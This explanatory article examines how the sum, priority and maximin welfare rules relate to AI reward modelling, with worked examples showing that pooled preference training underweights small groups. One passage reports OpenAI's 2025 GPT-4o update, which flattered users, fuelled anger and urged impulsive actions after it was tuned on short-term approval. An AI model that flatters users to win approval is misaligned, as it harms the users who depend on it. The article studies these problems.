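# Utilitarian, prioritarian and maximin weighting of wellbeing in AI objectives

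## What do the sum, priority and maximin rules say?

The language model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT answers a very large number of people, and its developers use human feedback to shape its behaviour. Almost any change suits some users better than others, so the training process has to contain a rule, deliberate or accidental, for trading one person's gain against another's loss. Moral philosophers and welfare economists have long studied such rules, and most of the debate centres on three. The utilitarian rule, or sum rule, favours the outcome with the largest total wellbeing. The prioritarian rule, or priority rule, also adds up wellbeing, but a gain of a given size counts for more the worse off its recipient is. The maximin rule favours the outcome in which the worst-off person or group is as well off as possible.

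Wellbeing here means how well a person's life or experience goes for them, which can differ from what the person says they prefer.

Developers adopt a position on distribution when they choose an objective, even if they never think about it. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, point out that any objective that maximises a plain average gives a unit of benefit the same weight whoever receives it, which is the utilitarian position. They add that researchers working on alignment (tuning models to human preferences) mostly maximise a single reward score and have not made welfare an explicit design principle.

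### How feedback becomes a trained model

Developers usually train a chat model in three stages. First, they take a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Second, they have it produce several replies to the same prompt and ask people which reply is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to score replies from these recorded judgments, called comparisons. Third, the developers adjust the language model so that its replies earn high scores. The language model in this role is called the policy, because it is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible replies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this pipeline as central to InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model for following instructions, and notes that companies in practice repeat the process many times, updating the comparisons and reward models.

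The mathematics is short. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the usual formula for the reward model R. For a prompt x, a preferred reply y₁ and a rejected reply y₂,

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that a person prefers y₁ is 50%; a gap of 1 makes it about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training moves the scores until these predicted chances fit the recorded comparisons as closely as possible. The policy then maximises the average of

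R(x, y) − β × (distance from the reference model),

where the reference model is a frozen earlier copy, the distance is a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ (the KL divergence), and β sets how heavily drift counts against the policy. Neither formula has a term for the person who made the comparison.

Some developers skip the separate reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the best-known way to do this, direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to the comparisons in one stage. Both approaches use people's judgements about which of two replies is better.

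### Why a count of votes is not enough

A comparison records which reply a person prefers but not how strongly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the format as simple but lists this as its weakness, since it "may hide intensity of preference". The omission does little harm when the goal is to predict which reply people will pick, but it matters a great deal for an objective about wellbeing, as a small example shows.

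Suppose developers must choose between three policies that affect ten users. Eight users belong to a majority group and two to a minority group. The minority users are disadvantaged, meaning that their wellbeing is low. Suppose also that someone can measure each user's wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 100, which is an optimistic assumption. Under policy A, each majority user is at 80 and each minority user is at 20. Under policy B, the levels are 74 and 36. Under policy C, they are 45 and 40.

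If the ten users vote, A beats B by eight to two and beats C by the same margin. If B is then improved so that minority users reach 45 instead of 36, the vote between A and B is still eight to two for A, because nobody's preference between them has changed. But total wellbeing under B has risen from 664 to 682, above A's 680, and B is now the best policy under the sum, priority and maximin rules. A majority vote can therefore fail to register a change that counts under all three rules. Even the sum rule, which gives nobody special treatment, differs from majority voting, because a few large gains can outweigh many small losses. All three rules require numerical measures of wellbeing that are comparable between users.

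Feedback also falls short because people sometimes approve of replies that do them no good. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explained that the company teaches its models partly with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and that this update had focused too much on short-term feedback. This is a company's account of its own mistake, and nobody measured the effects on users' lives, but it strongly suggests that users approved of replies that did not serve their wellbeing. OpenAI's remedy was to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which is presumably closer to wellbeing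 but not the same thing.

Researchers who apply the rules to language models mostly use a stand-in for wellbeing. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) wanted a model that could write statements a small group would agree on, about questions such as whether to lower speed limits. They asked British participants to write their opinions and then rate their agreement with candidate statements on a seven-point scale. They turned the ratings into comparisons and trained a reward model to predict, from a person's written opinion, which of two statements that person would prefer. They used the reward model's score for each person as that person's "utility", the usual word in economics and computer science for the quantity that the rules combine. They acknowledged assuming, for simplicity, that differences between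 scores are meaningful and that scores are comparable between people. But predicted agreement with a paragraph about speed limits is very different from how well someone's life goes, and rules applied to these scores distribute the former.

### The three rules at work

Economists state rules like these with a welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's wellbeing levels into one number for ranking outcomes. Adler and Norheim's *Prioritarianism in Practice* describes the procedure for government policy, and the same procedure works for language models. One first converts each possible outcome into a list of wellbeing numbers, one for each person, and then ranks the lists. The three rules use the same lists, so their moral disagreement is entirely about how to rank them.

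The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), an entry by Matthew Adler and Nils Holtug, gives the two additive formulas. If w₁ to w_N are the wellbeing levels of N people, the sum rule scores an outcome as

w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N,

and the priority rule scores it as

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N),

where g is a function that always rises but rises ever more slowly, so that its graph bends over. The bend does all the work. An extra unit of wellbeing moves a person further up the curve, in terms of g, if they start low than if they start high.

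The square root is one such function. Switching from A to B raises each minority user's wellbeing from 20 to 36, so its square root rises from 4.47 to 6.00, a gain of 1.53. Each majority user's wellbeing falls from 80 to 74, so its square root falls from 8.94 to 8.60, a loss of 0.34. The two minority users gain about 3.06 in total and the eight majority users lose about 2.74, so B is better by this measure. Without the square root, the switch lowers total wellbeing, because the minority users gain 32 units in total and the majority users lose 48.

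Maximin compares only the lowest levels, which are 20 under A, 36 under B and 40 under C, so it ranks C best. Each majority user is 29 units worse off under C than under B, but maximin gives this loss no weight because majority users are still better off than minority users.

| Policy | Each of 8 majority users | Each of 2 minority users | Total (sum rule) | Total of square roots (one priority rule) | Lowest level (maximin) |
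|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | **680** | 80.5 | 20 |
| B | 74 | 36 | 664 | **80.8** | 36 |
| C | 45 | 40 | 440 | 66.3 | **40** |

Each rule selects a different policy because the numbers were chosen carefully to produce that result. With the improved version of B, at 74 and 45, all three rules would select the same policy.

None of the three rules refers to minorities. All three are anonymous, meaning that swapping the names attached to the wellbeing levels does not change the result. In the example, the priority rule gives the two minority users extra weight because they are at 20 or 36, not because their group is small. If a small group of users were at 80 and the other eight were at 20, the rule would give the extra weight to the eight. Small groups are often badly off, so the two ideas are easy to confuse, but a rule that protected small groups as such would differ from all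 three.

### One number between the sum and the minimum

"The priority rule" is strictly the name of a whole family, with one member for every choice of g. Adler and Norheim stress this flexibility: a curve with almost no bend gives nearly the sum rule, and more and more bend brings the rule towards absolute priority for the worst off. Most applied work uses a version in which a single number, γ (gamma), sets the bend. With u for a user's wellbeing,

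W = Σ u^(1−γ) / (1−γ), for γ of 0 or more but not equal to 1,

W = Σ log u, for γ = 1.

The sign Σ means "add up over all users". The number γ measures inequality aversion, the extra weight that the worse off receive. At γ = 0 the formula is just the sum of wellbeing. At γ = 0.5 it is twice the sum of the square roots of wellbeing, and the factor of two doesn't change the ranking. Above γ = 1 the power u^(1−γ) falls as wellbeing rises, but dividing by the negative number 1−γ reverses this, so the score still goes up when anyone becomes better off.

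The formula divides by zero at γ = 1, so log u replaces each term there. Subtracting the constant 1/(1−γ) for each user does not affect any ranking, and it turns each term into (u^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ), which approaches log u as γ approaches 1. Adding logarithms ranks outcomes in the same order as multiplying the original numbers, so the rule at γ = 1 is the Nash product, which multiplies everyone's wellbeing together.

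A user's welfare weight, the amount that one more unit of their wellbeing adds to W, is u^(−γ). Under policy A, the majority users are four times as well off as the minority users, so a minority user's welfare weight is 4^γ times a majority user's. This ratio rises from 1 at γ = 0 to 2 at γ = 0.5, 4 at γ = 1 and 16 at γ = 2. At γ = 10 it is about a million, and the rule is hard to distinguish from maximin.

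The raw scores are hard to read because those for γ = 2 are small negative numbers and those for γ = 0 run into the hundreds. Bakker and colleagues use a more convenient form, which averages the powers and then undoes the power at the end. The result is the wellbeing level that, if every user had it, would be exactly as good as the actual unequal distribution. The ranking is the same as with the first formula. The levels for the running example are as follows.

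| γ | A | B | C | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum rule) | 68.0 | 66.4 | 44.0 | A |
| 0.5 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 44.0 | B |
| 1 (Nash product) | 60.6 | 64.1 | 44.0 | B |
| 2 | 50.0 | 61.1 | 43.9 | B |
| 10 | 23.9 | 43.0 | 43.4 | C |
| limit at infinity (maximin) | 20.0 | 36.0 | 40.0 | C |

Policy C's value barely changes over most of the range of γ, because its distribution is nearly equal and aversion to inequality has little effect on it. Policy A's value falls steeply as γ rises. Policy A is best for γ below about 0.4, B is best from there to about 9.5, and C is best above that.

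The middle range is wide because the two moves trade wellbeing at very different rates. Going from A to B, majority users lose 1.5 units for every unit that minority users gain, which fairly mild priority is enough to justify. Going from B to C, they lose 29 units for every unit gained, which only an extreme weighting can justify. In this example at least, the priority rule and maximin are very different, although much of the argument about them treats them as similar. Someone could hold quite a strong version of the priority rule and still agree with the utilitarian that C is a terrible choice.

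A rule can give priority to the worse off and still agree with the sum rule. The priority view owes its place in philosophy to a 1991 lecture by Derek Parfit, who held that "Benefitting people matters more the worse off these people are." His opening case, borrowed from Thomas Nagel, concerns a parent with a healthy child and a child with a serious health condition. As Adler and Norheim report the numbers, a move to the city would put the healthy child at 20 and the ill child at 10, and a move to the suburb would put them at 25 and 9. The sum rule favours the suburb, by 34 to 30, but Parfit argued that a believer in priority could favour the city. The Nash product still favours the suburb, by 225 to 200, and within the γ family the city comes out ahead only when γ is above about 1.9. Giving priority to the worse off therefore doesn't settle the case unless the value of γ is also specified.

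One reason to use this family, rather than other curves that bend, is that a few modest-looking requirements leave no alternative. Suppose that an outcome should rank higher whenever someone gains and nobody loses, and that it should not matter which person has which level of wellbeing. Suppose also that the ranking should not jump when wellbeing changes slightly, and should not depend on people whom the choice does not affect. Such a ranking must add up some function of each person's wellbeing. If the ranking should also stay the same when everyone's wellbeing is multiplied by the same positive number, as when the units change, the function must be a power or a logarithm, as in the formula above. A last requirement, that inequality should never count in an outcome's favour, rules out negative values of γ. Bakker and colleagues rely on a result of this kind when they say that six axioms lead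 to the family. A critic would probably challenge the requirement about units, because it presupposes that wellbeing has a true zero, as length does and temperature in Celsius does not.

The zero matters for another reason. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), which defines Nash welfare as the average logarithm of utility, notes that every utility must then be strictly positive. As one user's wellbeing approaches zero its logarithm heads to minus infinity, and no benefit to anyone else can make up for that. The same is true for every γ above 1. Some designers want this property. *GTAlign* (2025) trains a language model on the square root of the product of two welfare scores, one for the user and one for the model itself, and its justification for the formula includes the principle that social welfare should not rise while either side is stuck at zero. (That is the Nash product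 applied between a user and a machine. It does nothing to divide benefits among users.)

Papers differ in the symbol and scale they use for this parameter. Bakker and colleagues write γ as α. *GTAlign* uses ρ, *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses p and *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) uses q for the exponent, which equals 1 − γ. An exponent of 1 therefore gives the sum rule and an exponent of 0 gives the Nash product, the reverse of what those values of γ give. Maximin corresponds to an exponent of minus infinity. *Optimal Voting* also lets p go to plus infinity, where only the best-off person counts. It describes that case as largely representing unfairness and includes it mainly because the formula covers it.

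*When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) uses γ as it appears here and shows how it could change a chatbot's behaviour. The paper models an assistant that has to guess a user's preferences on a set of yes-or-no features, such as whether a traveller would like each of several expensive activities. The assistant may ask about some features before it answers, but every question takes effort from the user. Users come from two groups with broadly opposite tastes. Under the sum rule, if one group is small enough, the assistant does best to ask nothing and assume the majority's tastes. The few budget travellers then get a luxury itinerary every time, because asking about their preferences would annoy everyone else.

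As γ rises, the best reply starts to hedge between the groups, and the best number of questions changes. Park and colleagues tested this with a survey in which 5,000 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. The assistant had to work out which kinds were in a person's top two, and each question reduced the user's utility by 0.3 of the value of a correct guess. The best number of questions was four under the sum rule and for small values of γ, and nine at γ = 5. At γ = 10 it was best to ask about all ten kinds. These results were calculated from people's tastes, and no chatbot was tested. More concern for the worse off doesn't always mean more questions. In the theoretical version, where a question reduces utility by as much as a correct guess adds, the best number for fairly predictable users rises at first and then falls back to zero as γ grows, because the effort of answering is a further loss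 for someone already badly served.

### Transfers, ties and ranks

The sum rule and the priority rule treat pure transfers of wellbeing differently, whatever the value of γ. Under the Pigou–Dalton principle, an outcome gets better when a better-off person gives up some wellbeing, a worse-off person gains the same amount, the gap between them shrinks and nobody else is affected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with four people at levels (10, 2, 25, 5). Moving 3 units from the first person to the second gives (7, 5, 25, 5), which is better according to the principle. The sum rule fails the strict form of the principle because both lists add up to 42, so it ranks them equal. Every priority rule satisfies it, because the curve g is steeper at 2 than at 10.

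Plain maximin favors a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one only if it raises the lowest level. It ranks the earlier transfer as an improvement because the lowest level rises from 2 to 5. If 3 units instead go from the person at 25 in the original list to the person at 5, the lowest level is still 2, so maximin ranks the two distributions equally, even though the transfer narrows a large gap.

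In the running example, a pure transfer under policy A would take 1 unit from each of the eight majority users and give 4 to each of the two minority users, leaving them at 79 and 24. The total remains 680, so the sum rule ranks the two distributions equally, while maximin and every priority rule rank the new one higher. The actual switch from A to B is harder to judge, because a third of what the majority users give up reaches no one. The Pigou–Dalton principle doesn't cover transfers with such losses. The value of γ determines how much loss to accept.

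Leximin breaks maximin's ties. It compares the worst-off people first and, if they are equally well off in both outcomes, compares the second worst off, and so on until it finds a difference. Suppose a fourth policy put all ten users at 40. Maximin ranks it level with C because the minimum is 40 in both, even though eight users are better off under C and nobody is worse off. Leximin prefers C. It also satisfies the strict form of Pigou–Dalton, so philosophers who defend absolute priority for the worst off usually mean leximin when they are being careful. Adler and Norheim treat it as roughly what John Rawls, the philosopher most closely linked with maximin, had in mind. Leximin is hard to use in training, which needs a numerical score, because Adler and Norheim point out that no such score can represent it. It is also discontinuous: the smallest improvement at the bottom outweighs any loss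 above it, so a tiny error in measuring the worst-off user's wellbeing can reverse the ranking. An engineer who wants leximin can instead use a large finite γ, since for any given pair of outcomes a large enough γ gives the same ranking as leximin.

Rank-weighted sums, or generalised Gini rules, give the largest weight to the lowest wellbeing level, the next largest to the second lowest, and so on. With weights of 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1 for the ten users, A scores 3,260, B scores 3,348 and C scores 2,380, so B is best. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* notes that the family includes the sum rule, with all weights equal, and maximin, with all the weight on the lowest level. If the weights strictly decrease from the lowest level to the highest, the rule also satisfies Pigou–Dalton in its strict form. A person's weight depends on how many people are below them,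 whereas under the priority rule it depends only on their own level. If two new users arrived at a level of 10, the minority users would therefore move up from the two lowest places and have smaller weights than the newcomers, even though their own wellbeing had not changed.

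## How much weight do minority and disadvantaged users get in current reward modelling?

Current reward modelling does not follow utilitarian, prioritarian or maximin weighting. In a pooled reward model, which is fitted to all users' comparisons together, a group's influence depends mainly on how many comparisons its members supply. This follows from the formula developers use to fit the model, whether or not anyone has considered if it is fair.

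### What a pooled model fits

The formula in the previous section for the chance that a person prefers one reply to another is called the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. The function σ in it is σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Developers fit the scores by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the data:

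Loss = − average of log σ(R(x, preferred reply) − R(x, rejected reply)).

A comparison adds about 0.11 to the total before averaging if the model gave a 90% chance to the choice the person made, and 2.30 if it gave that choice a 10% chance. Every comparison counts equally in the average.

Suppose the comparisons come from several groups, and each group has its own probability of preferring reply 1. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the pooled model's loss is lowest when it predicts the average of these probabilities, with each group weighted by its share of the comparisons.

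Take a single pair of replies. A majority group supplies 80% of the comparisons and prefers reply 1 with probability 0.9. A minority group supplies the other 20% and prefers reply 1 with probability 0.1. The pooled probability is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The reward gap behind this prediction is log(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05 in favour of reply 1. The majority's comparisons alone would give a gap of 2.20 in favour of reply 1, and the minority's alone would give the same gap in favour of reply 2. Including the minority's feedback roughly halves the majority's gap, but the pooled model still scores reply 1 higher, even though nine in ten minority users prefer reply 2.

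A group's weight depends on its share of comparisons, not its share of users. If minority users are 20% of the population but each supplies half as many comparisons as a majority user, their share of comparisons drops to 11% and the gap widens to 1.46. People who rarely rate replies therefore lose influence even if they use the chatbot as much as anyone else.

The next stage of training can shrink the minority's influence further, by turning a modest lead in the comparisons into near-certainty in the chatbot's behaviour. The policy that maximises the objective in the previous section multiplies each reply's probability under the reference model by exp(R/β), where β is the penalty on drift. If the reference model gives the two replies equal probability and β is 1, the policy gives reply 2 in 26% of cases, in line with the pooled preferences. This falls to 11% at β = 0.5 and to about one in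 35,000 at β = 0.1.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about the milder case, in which the policy chooses between two replies with the probabilities that the fitted model predicts. The proof assumes that people's utilities are linear in a fixed set of features of the replies, and that the questions in training resemble those in use. Under these assumptions, the pooled model has the same effect on everyone's expected welfare as a lottery that picks a rater at random for each question and follows that rater's choice. In that lottery, a group that supplies 20% of the comparisons on every question decides 20% of the time. This is a kind of proportional fairness, but it takes no account of how much each question matters to anybody, and a policy trained with a small β does not preserve it.

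### Why this is not the sum rule

The sum rule depends on how much each person gains or loses, which a single comparison does not record. Strength of preference does enter indirectly, because the Bradley–Terry model assumes that people choose more consistently when one reply is much better for them than the other. A group that picks reply 2 in 99 cases out of 100 presumably sees a bigger difference than a group that picks it in 60. But consistency is a poor guide to how much a choice affects people's wellbeing. For example, almost everyone prefers a reply with its spelling mistake corrected, even though the correction makes almost nobody's life better.

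Even if consistency measured strength perfectly, the pooled model would not add the strengths up. In the worked pair, the average of the two groups' reward gaps is 0.8 × 2.20 − 0.2 × 2.20 = 1.32, whereas the pooled gap is 1.05, so pooling slightly favours the minority here. If minority users cared so much that they chose reply 2 every time, the pooled probability would fall from 0.74 to 0.72 and the gap from 1.05 to 0.94. Neither could fall further, however much they cared. The sum rule would switch to reply 2 once a minority user had more than four times as much at stake as a majority user.

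*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which the pooled model is badly wrong by the standard of the sum rule. Seventy percent of users gain 1 unit of utility from an option and the other 30% lose 10, so the option lowers average utility by 2.3 units. The majority chooses it only 73% of the time because its preference is weak, and the minority almost never chooses it, which gives a pooled probability of about 51%. The pooled model therefore scores the option above the alternative, and would still do so if the minority lost 100 or 1,000 units.

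Aouad and colleagues also work out how pooled training weights each user, assuming linear utilities and normally distributed differences between replies. The pooled model then recovers a weighted average of users' preferences. Each user's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over the pairs of replies, where p is the chance that the user picks the first reply, so users with strong preferences get less weight. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a user who is equally likely to pick either reply, 0.09 for one who picks the same reply 90% of the time and about 0.01 for one who does so 99% of the time.

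The paper's further claim that users who care most strongly are ignored in the limit seems overstated. As a user's preferences grow stronger, their weight falls at about the same rate, so the product of the two approaches a ceiling rather than zero. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove, in a similar linear model, that a rater always gains some influence by exaggerating the strength of their preferences, which would be impossible if the strongest preferences counted for nothing. The ceiling is still a serious problem for a small group with a lot at stake, because once its members are choosing consistently, they have no further way to show how much they stand to lose.

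Information about how strongly people prefer a reply is lost when their judgements are reduced to comparisons. Pooling feedback anonymously would not cause this loss by itself. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that if people reported numerical utilities and the model fitted them by least squares (the ordinary method for fitting averages), it would converge to the average utility of each reply. The model would have no more information about who gave each rating than a pooled reward model has. This would be the sum rule, provided that the numbers measured wellbeing and were comparable between people, and that each group supplied feedback in proportion to its size.

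### A Borda count in place of a sum

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled training produces a reward model that ranks replies by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory, rather than by the sum of people's utilities. The Borda count of a reply is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another reply, averaged over the other replies. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model flexible enough to give any score to any reply.

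The policies from the first section show what difference this makes. Eight majority users have wellbeing of 80 under policy A, 74 under B and 45 under C, while two minority users have 20, 36 and 40. If all ten users compare the policies in pairs and always choose the one that is better for them, A wins 80% of the votes against each rival, so its average is 0.8. B wins 20% against A and 80% against C, for an average of 0.5. C's average is 0.2. The Borda count ranks A first, as the sum rule does.

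The improved version of B, with minority users at 45, is best under all three welfare rules. Because everyone prefers this version to C, B's average rises to 0.6 and C's falls to 0.1. A remains first at 0.8, so the Borda count gives a different winner from all three rules.

Adding three more policies, each of which puts majority users at 60 and minority users at 30, moves B ahead of A, even though nobody's wellbeing under either policy has changed. A still wins 80% of the votes against every rival. B still loses to A by eight votes to two, but everyone prefers it to the other four policies, so its average is now 0.84, compared with 0.80 for A.

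Minority users rank four policies between B and A, and majority users rank none there, so the tally now reflects that minority users have more at stake in the choice between A and B. This is another indirect way for strength of preference to enter a pooled model, but it is unreliable because it depends on which alternatives the developers happened to include. Three more policies that minority users ranked below A would not have provided this information.

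*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 survey, counts it as a failure of Borda's rule that it can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head, and describes pooled reward models as inheriting this failure. In the example with six policies, the Borda count passes over A, which is such an option, and picks the policy that the sum, priority and maximin rules all favour. Whether this departure from majority voting is a fault depends on whether one thinks majorities should get their way regardless of the stakes.

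The theorem is an idealisation. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reports an objection from Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce an enormous range of related replies, and the model changes while developers are still collecting comparisons. Real reward models must also generalise from a small sample of pairs. The Borda count is probably best seen as a description of the loss function's target, not a prediction of how a particular commercial model will score a particular reply.

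### How far pooled training falls short of the sum rule

*The Sign Estimator*, by Aouad and colleagues, makes a small change to the loss, dropping the logarithm and counting only whether the model ranks each pair in the same order as the person did. The loss is then lowest when the model ranks each pair as the majority does, however narrow the majority. If users' utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority's preferred option also has the higher average utility, so the method recovers the sum rule's ranking.

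The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. Each was a "digital twin", a language model prompted with a summary of one real person's answers to a survey of about 500 questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one reply to the other in 43,834 pairs from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. The researchers fitted a utility function to each twin and used the average of these functions as the standard of comparison. With about 200,000 training comparisons, ordinary pooled training disagreed with this average on 12% or 13% of pairs, while the sign estimator disagreed on about 8%. The sign estimator also reduced the angle between the estimated preferences and the true average from 63° to 41°, where 0° would be a perfect match.

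These figures suggest that pooled training gets most pairs right under the sum rule, at least in a population that mostly agrees. On average, two randomly chosen twins differed by only 10 percentage points in their chance of preferring a given reply. The sign estimator still helped even though the simulated population did not exactly satisfy the symmetry assumption. But it is a doubtful remedy for minority users, because the assumption fails when a small group has much more at stake than everyone else. In that situation, siding with the majority is a mistake under the sum rule. In the example with the 70% and the 30%, the sign estimator would also choose the harmful option, and it would still choose A over the improved version of B.

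In August 2026 Wojtowicz and colleagues described the shortfall more generally. They treat each rater's answers to each question as a training source, and ask how total welfare would change if that source had slightly more weight. When pooled training stops, these changes average zero across all the sources. The sum rule requires weights that maximise total welfare, and under those weights the change for every source must be zero. Otherwise, shifting weight from sources with negative effects to sources with positive ones would raise the total.

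The worked pair shows why the average condition guarantees so little. The majority's probability of preferring reply 1 is 0.9, which is 0.16 above the pooled figure, and the minority's is 0.64 below it. Multiplied by the groups' shares, these deviations are 0.128 and −0.128, which cancel. The formula then multiplies each source's deviation by the sensitivity of total welfare to the question to get that source's effect on welfare. Because this sensitivity is the same for both groups, the effects cancel whatever its value, whether reply 1 is mildly annoying or disastrous for minority users.

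In the worst case, the shortfall has no limit. The proof uses the pattern described above, in which a large majority has a weak preference and a small group has a very strong preference the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues then looked at people's real choices about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems and replies from language models. They tested a lottery that picks a person at random and follows their preference, which pooled training resembles when people answer consistently. They found that the lottery lost only a limited fraction of the best possible total welfare, because the damaging pattern was not generally present.

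This is fairly reassuring for a utilitarian, with two caveats. The researchers inferred how strongly people felt from their choices, so they could not detect stakes that those choices did not reveal. A small loss in total welfare can also include a large loss for one person. Among 2,387 people who had compared replies from language models, pooled training left some worse off than if the model had chosen between the replies at random. The policy with the highest total welfare also did this to some people, so replacing pooled training with a perfect version of the sum rule would not prevent it.

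### Accuracy for a shrinking minority

Chakraborty and colleagues tested how well a single reward model predicts a minority's preferences as the minority's share of the feedback falls. They used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different preferences, trained the model on the combined comparisons while varying the ratio of majority to minority users, and measured how often it predicted each group's choices on test data.

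| Majority to minority users | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Average of the two groups | Average weighted by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

Accuracy for the minority falls from 0.704 to 0.42, which is worse than chance. A reward model this inaccurate will push the policy towards the reply the group likes less on most of the tested pairs. Most of the drop occurs by a ratio of 2:1, when the minority is a third of users and accuracy is already below 0.5. Shrinking the group to an eleventh of users lowers accuracy by only another seven points.

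The last column, which is not from the paper, weights each group's accuracy by its share of users. This approximates the overall accuracy a developer would measure on test data with the same mix of groups as the training set. It is 0.689 at 10:1 and 0.686 at 1:1, so the model that fails the minority looks as good as the one that serves both groups. A developer would have to know which group each test comparison came from to notice the difference.

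Where developers lack that information, Siththaranjan and colleagues' method could give a partial warning. Their model estimates a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single score, and a wide range suggests that people disagree for reasons not included in the model's input. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful replies were and others how harmless. The model detected the conflict without being told which criterion each rater had used. Such a warning shows that people disagree about a reply, but not who is losing out or how badly off they are.

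The table has obvious limits. GPT-4 played the raters, each group had a uniform set of instructions, and real people are both less consistent and less neatly divided. An earlier and smaller experiment in the same paper gave a similar result without simulated people. The researchers took film reviews and generated preferences by rule: 80% of the comparisons favoured positive sentiment and 20% favoured short replies. After training on the pooled data, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, wrote very positive text and ignored the wish for brevity. These two aims are compatible, since a review can be both short and positive, so the neglect of the minority was not forced by a real conflict of interests. (The paper also proposes a maximin method of training, and a later section covers how the resulting policies performed.)

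The same paper gives a mathematical lower bound on how badly a pooled model must serve a group. It defines the group's alignment gap as the difference between two scores on the training objective, both calculated with the group's own reward function: the score of a policy tailored to the group, and the score of the policy trained on pooled feedback. The bound is

alignment gap ≥ [λ / (64 β² L)] × [ε (1 − s) / D²].

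Here s is the group's share of the comparisons, and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. With only two groups, ε is the distance between their preferences, which is 0.8 in the worked example, where the groups' probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. As before, β is the penalty on drift. D limits the size of the numerical features that describe a reply, λ measures how well the data cover those features, and L is a constant from the proof. The guaranteed gap is larger when the group has unusual preferences, when it supplies few comparisons, and when a weaker penalty lets the policy move further toward high rewards.

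For the worked pair, ε(1 − s) is 0.64 for the minority and 0.16 for the majority, so the guaranteed gap is four times as large for the minority. This exact ratio may not be reliable, because the proof sketch squares the mismatch between the pooled reward and the group's own, which suggests the bound should contain ε² and (1 − s)², but the published formula has no squares. Since ε and 1 − s are both between 0 and 1, squaring them would make the guaranteed gap smaller, but it would still grow as ε rises and shrink as s rises.

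Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, which can sound stronger than it is. The bound compares the pooled policy with one tailored to a single group. If two groups want incompatible things, no single policy can match the tailored policy for both, whichever welfare rule its developers follow. The result is more useful for showing how pooled training divides this unavoidable gap, since a group's minimum gap grows as its share of the feedback shrinks.

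### Small groups and badly off groups

The formulas above don't include anyone's level of wellbeing. They show that pooled training tends to underserve groups that supply little feedback and have unusual preferences, whether they are rich or poor. If the 20% in the worked pair were wealthy investors and the 80% were people in debt, the pooled probability would still be 0.74, and the people in debt would get the reply they wanted. Disadvantaged users lose out in pooled training when they also supply a small share of the feedback, want something different from everyone else and have more at stake.

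Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that builds a chatbot to help high school students apply to college and asks its customers which replies they find helpful. Most of the customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States, so the chatbot learns to mention it less often. Most users are marginally better off, but the low-income students who needed the information may not find out how they could afford college. Prioritarian and maximin rules could condemn this outcome, and so could a utilitarian sum if the low-income students' losses outweigh the small gains to everyone else.

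It is harder to establish how often real reward models fail disadvantaged people. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) audited seven open reward models using 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. It had each model score every possible answer, converted the scores into a distribution of opinions, and compared that distribution with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

The reward models best matched the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked consistently well, while some religious groups and people at the political extremes ranked badly. The models therefore did not simply favour privileged groups. The ordering of groups was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean identical orderings). The correlation was only 0.42 for education groups but 0.91 for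 income groups, so the finding about low incomes did not depend on one or two unusual models.

This may not be good news for poorer users. A reward model can match someone's opinions on science or politics without favouring useful answers about their rent. The method may also favour some groups simply because their members disagree more with one another. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer, the resulting distribution is nearly flat and will best match those groups. The audit compares finished models with survey answers, so it cannot show whether a group's share of the training comparisons explains how well the models match its views.

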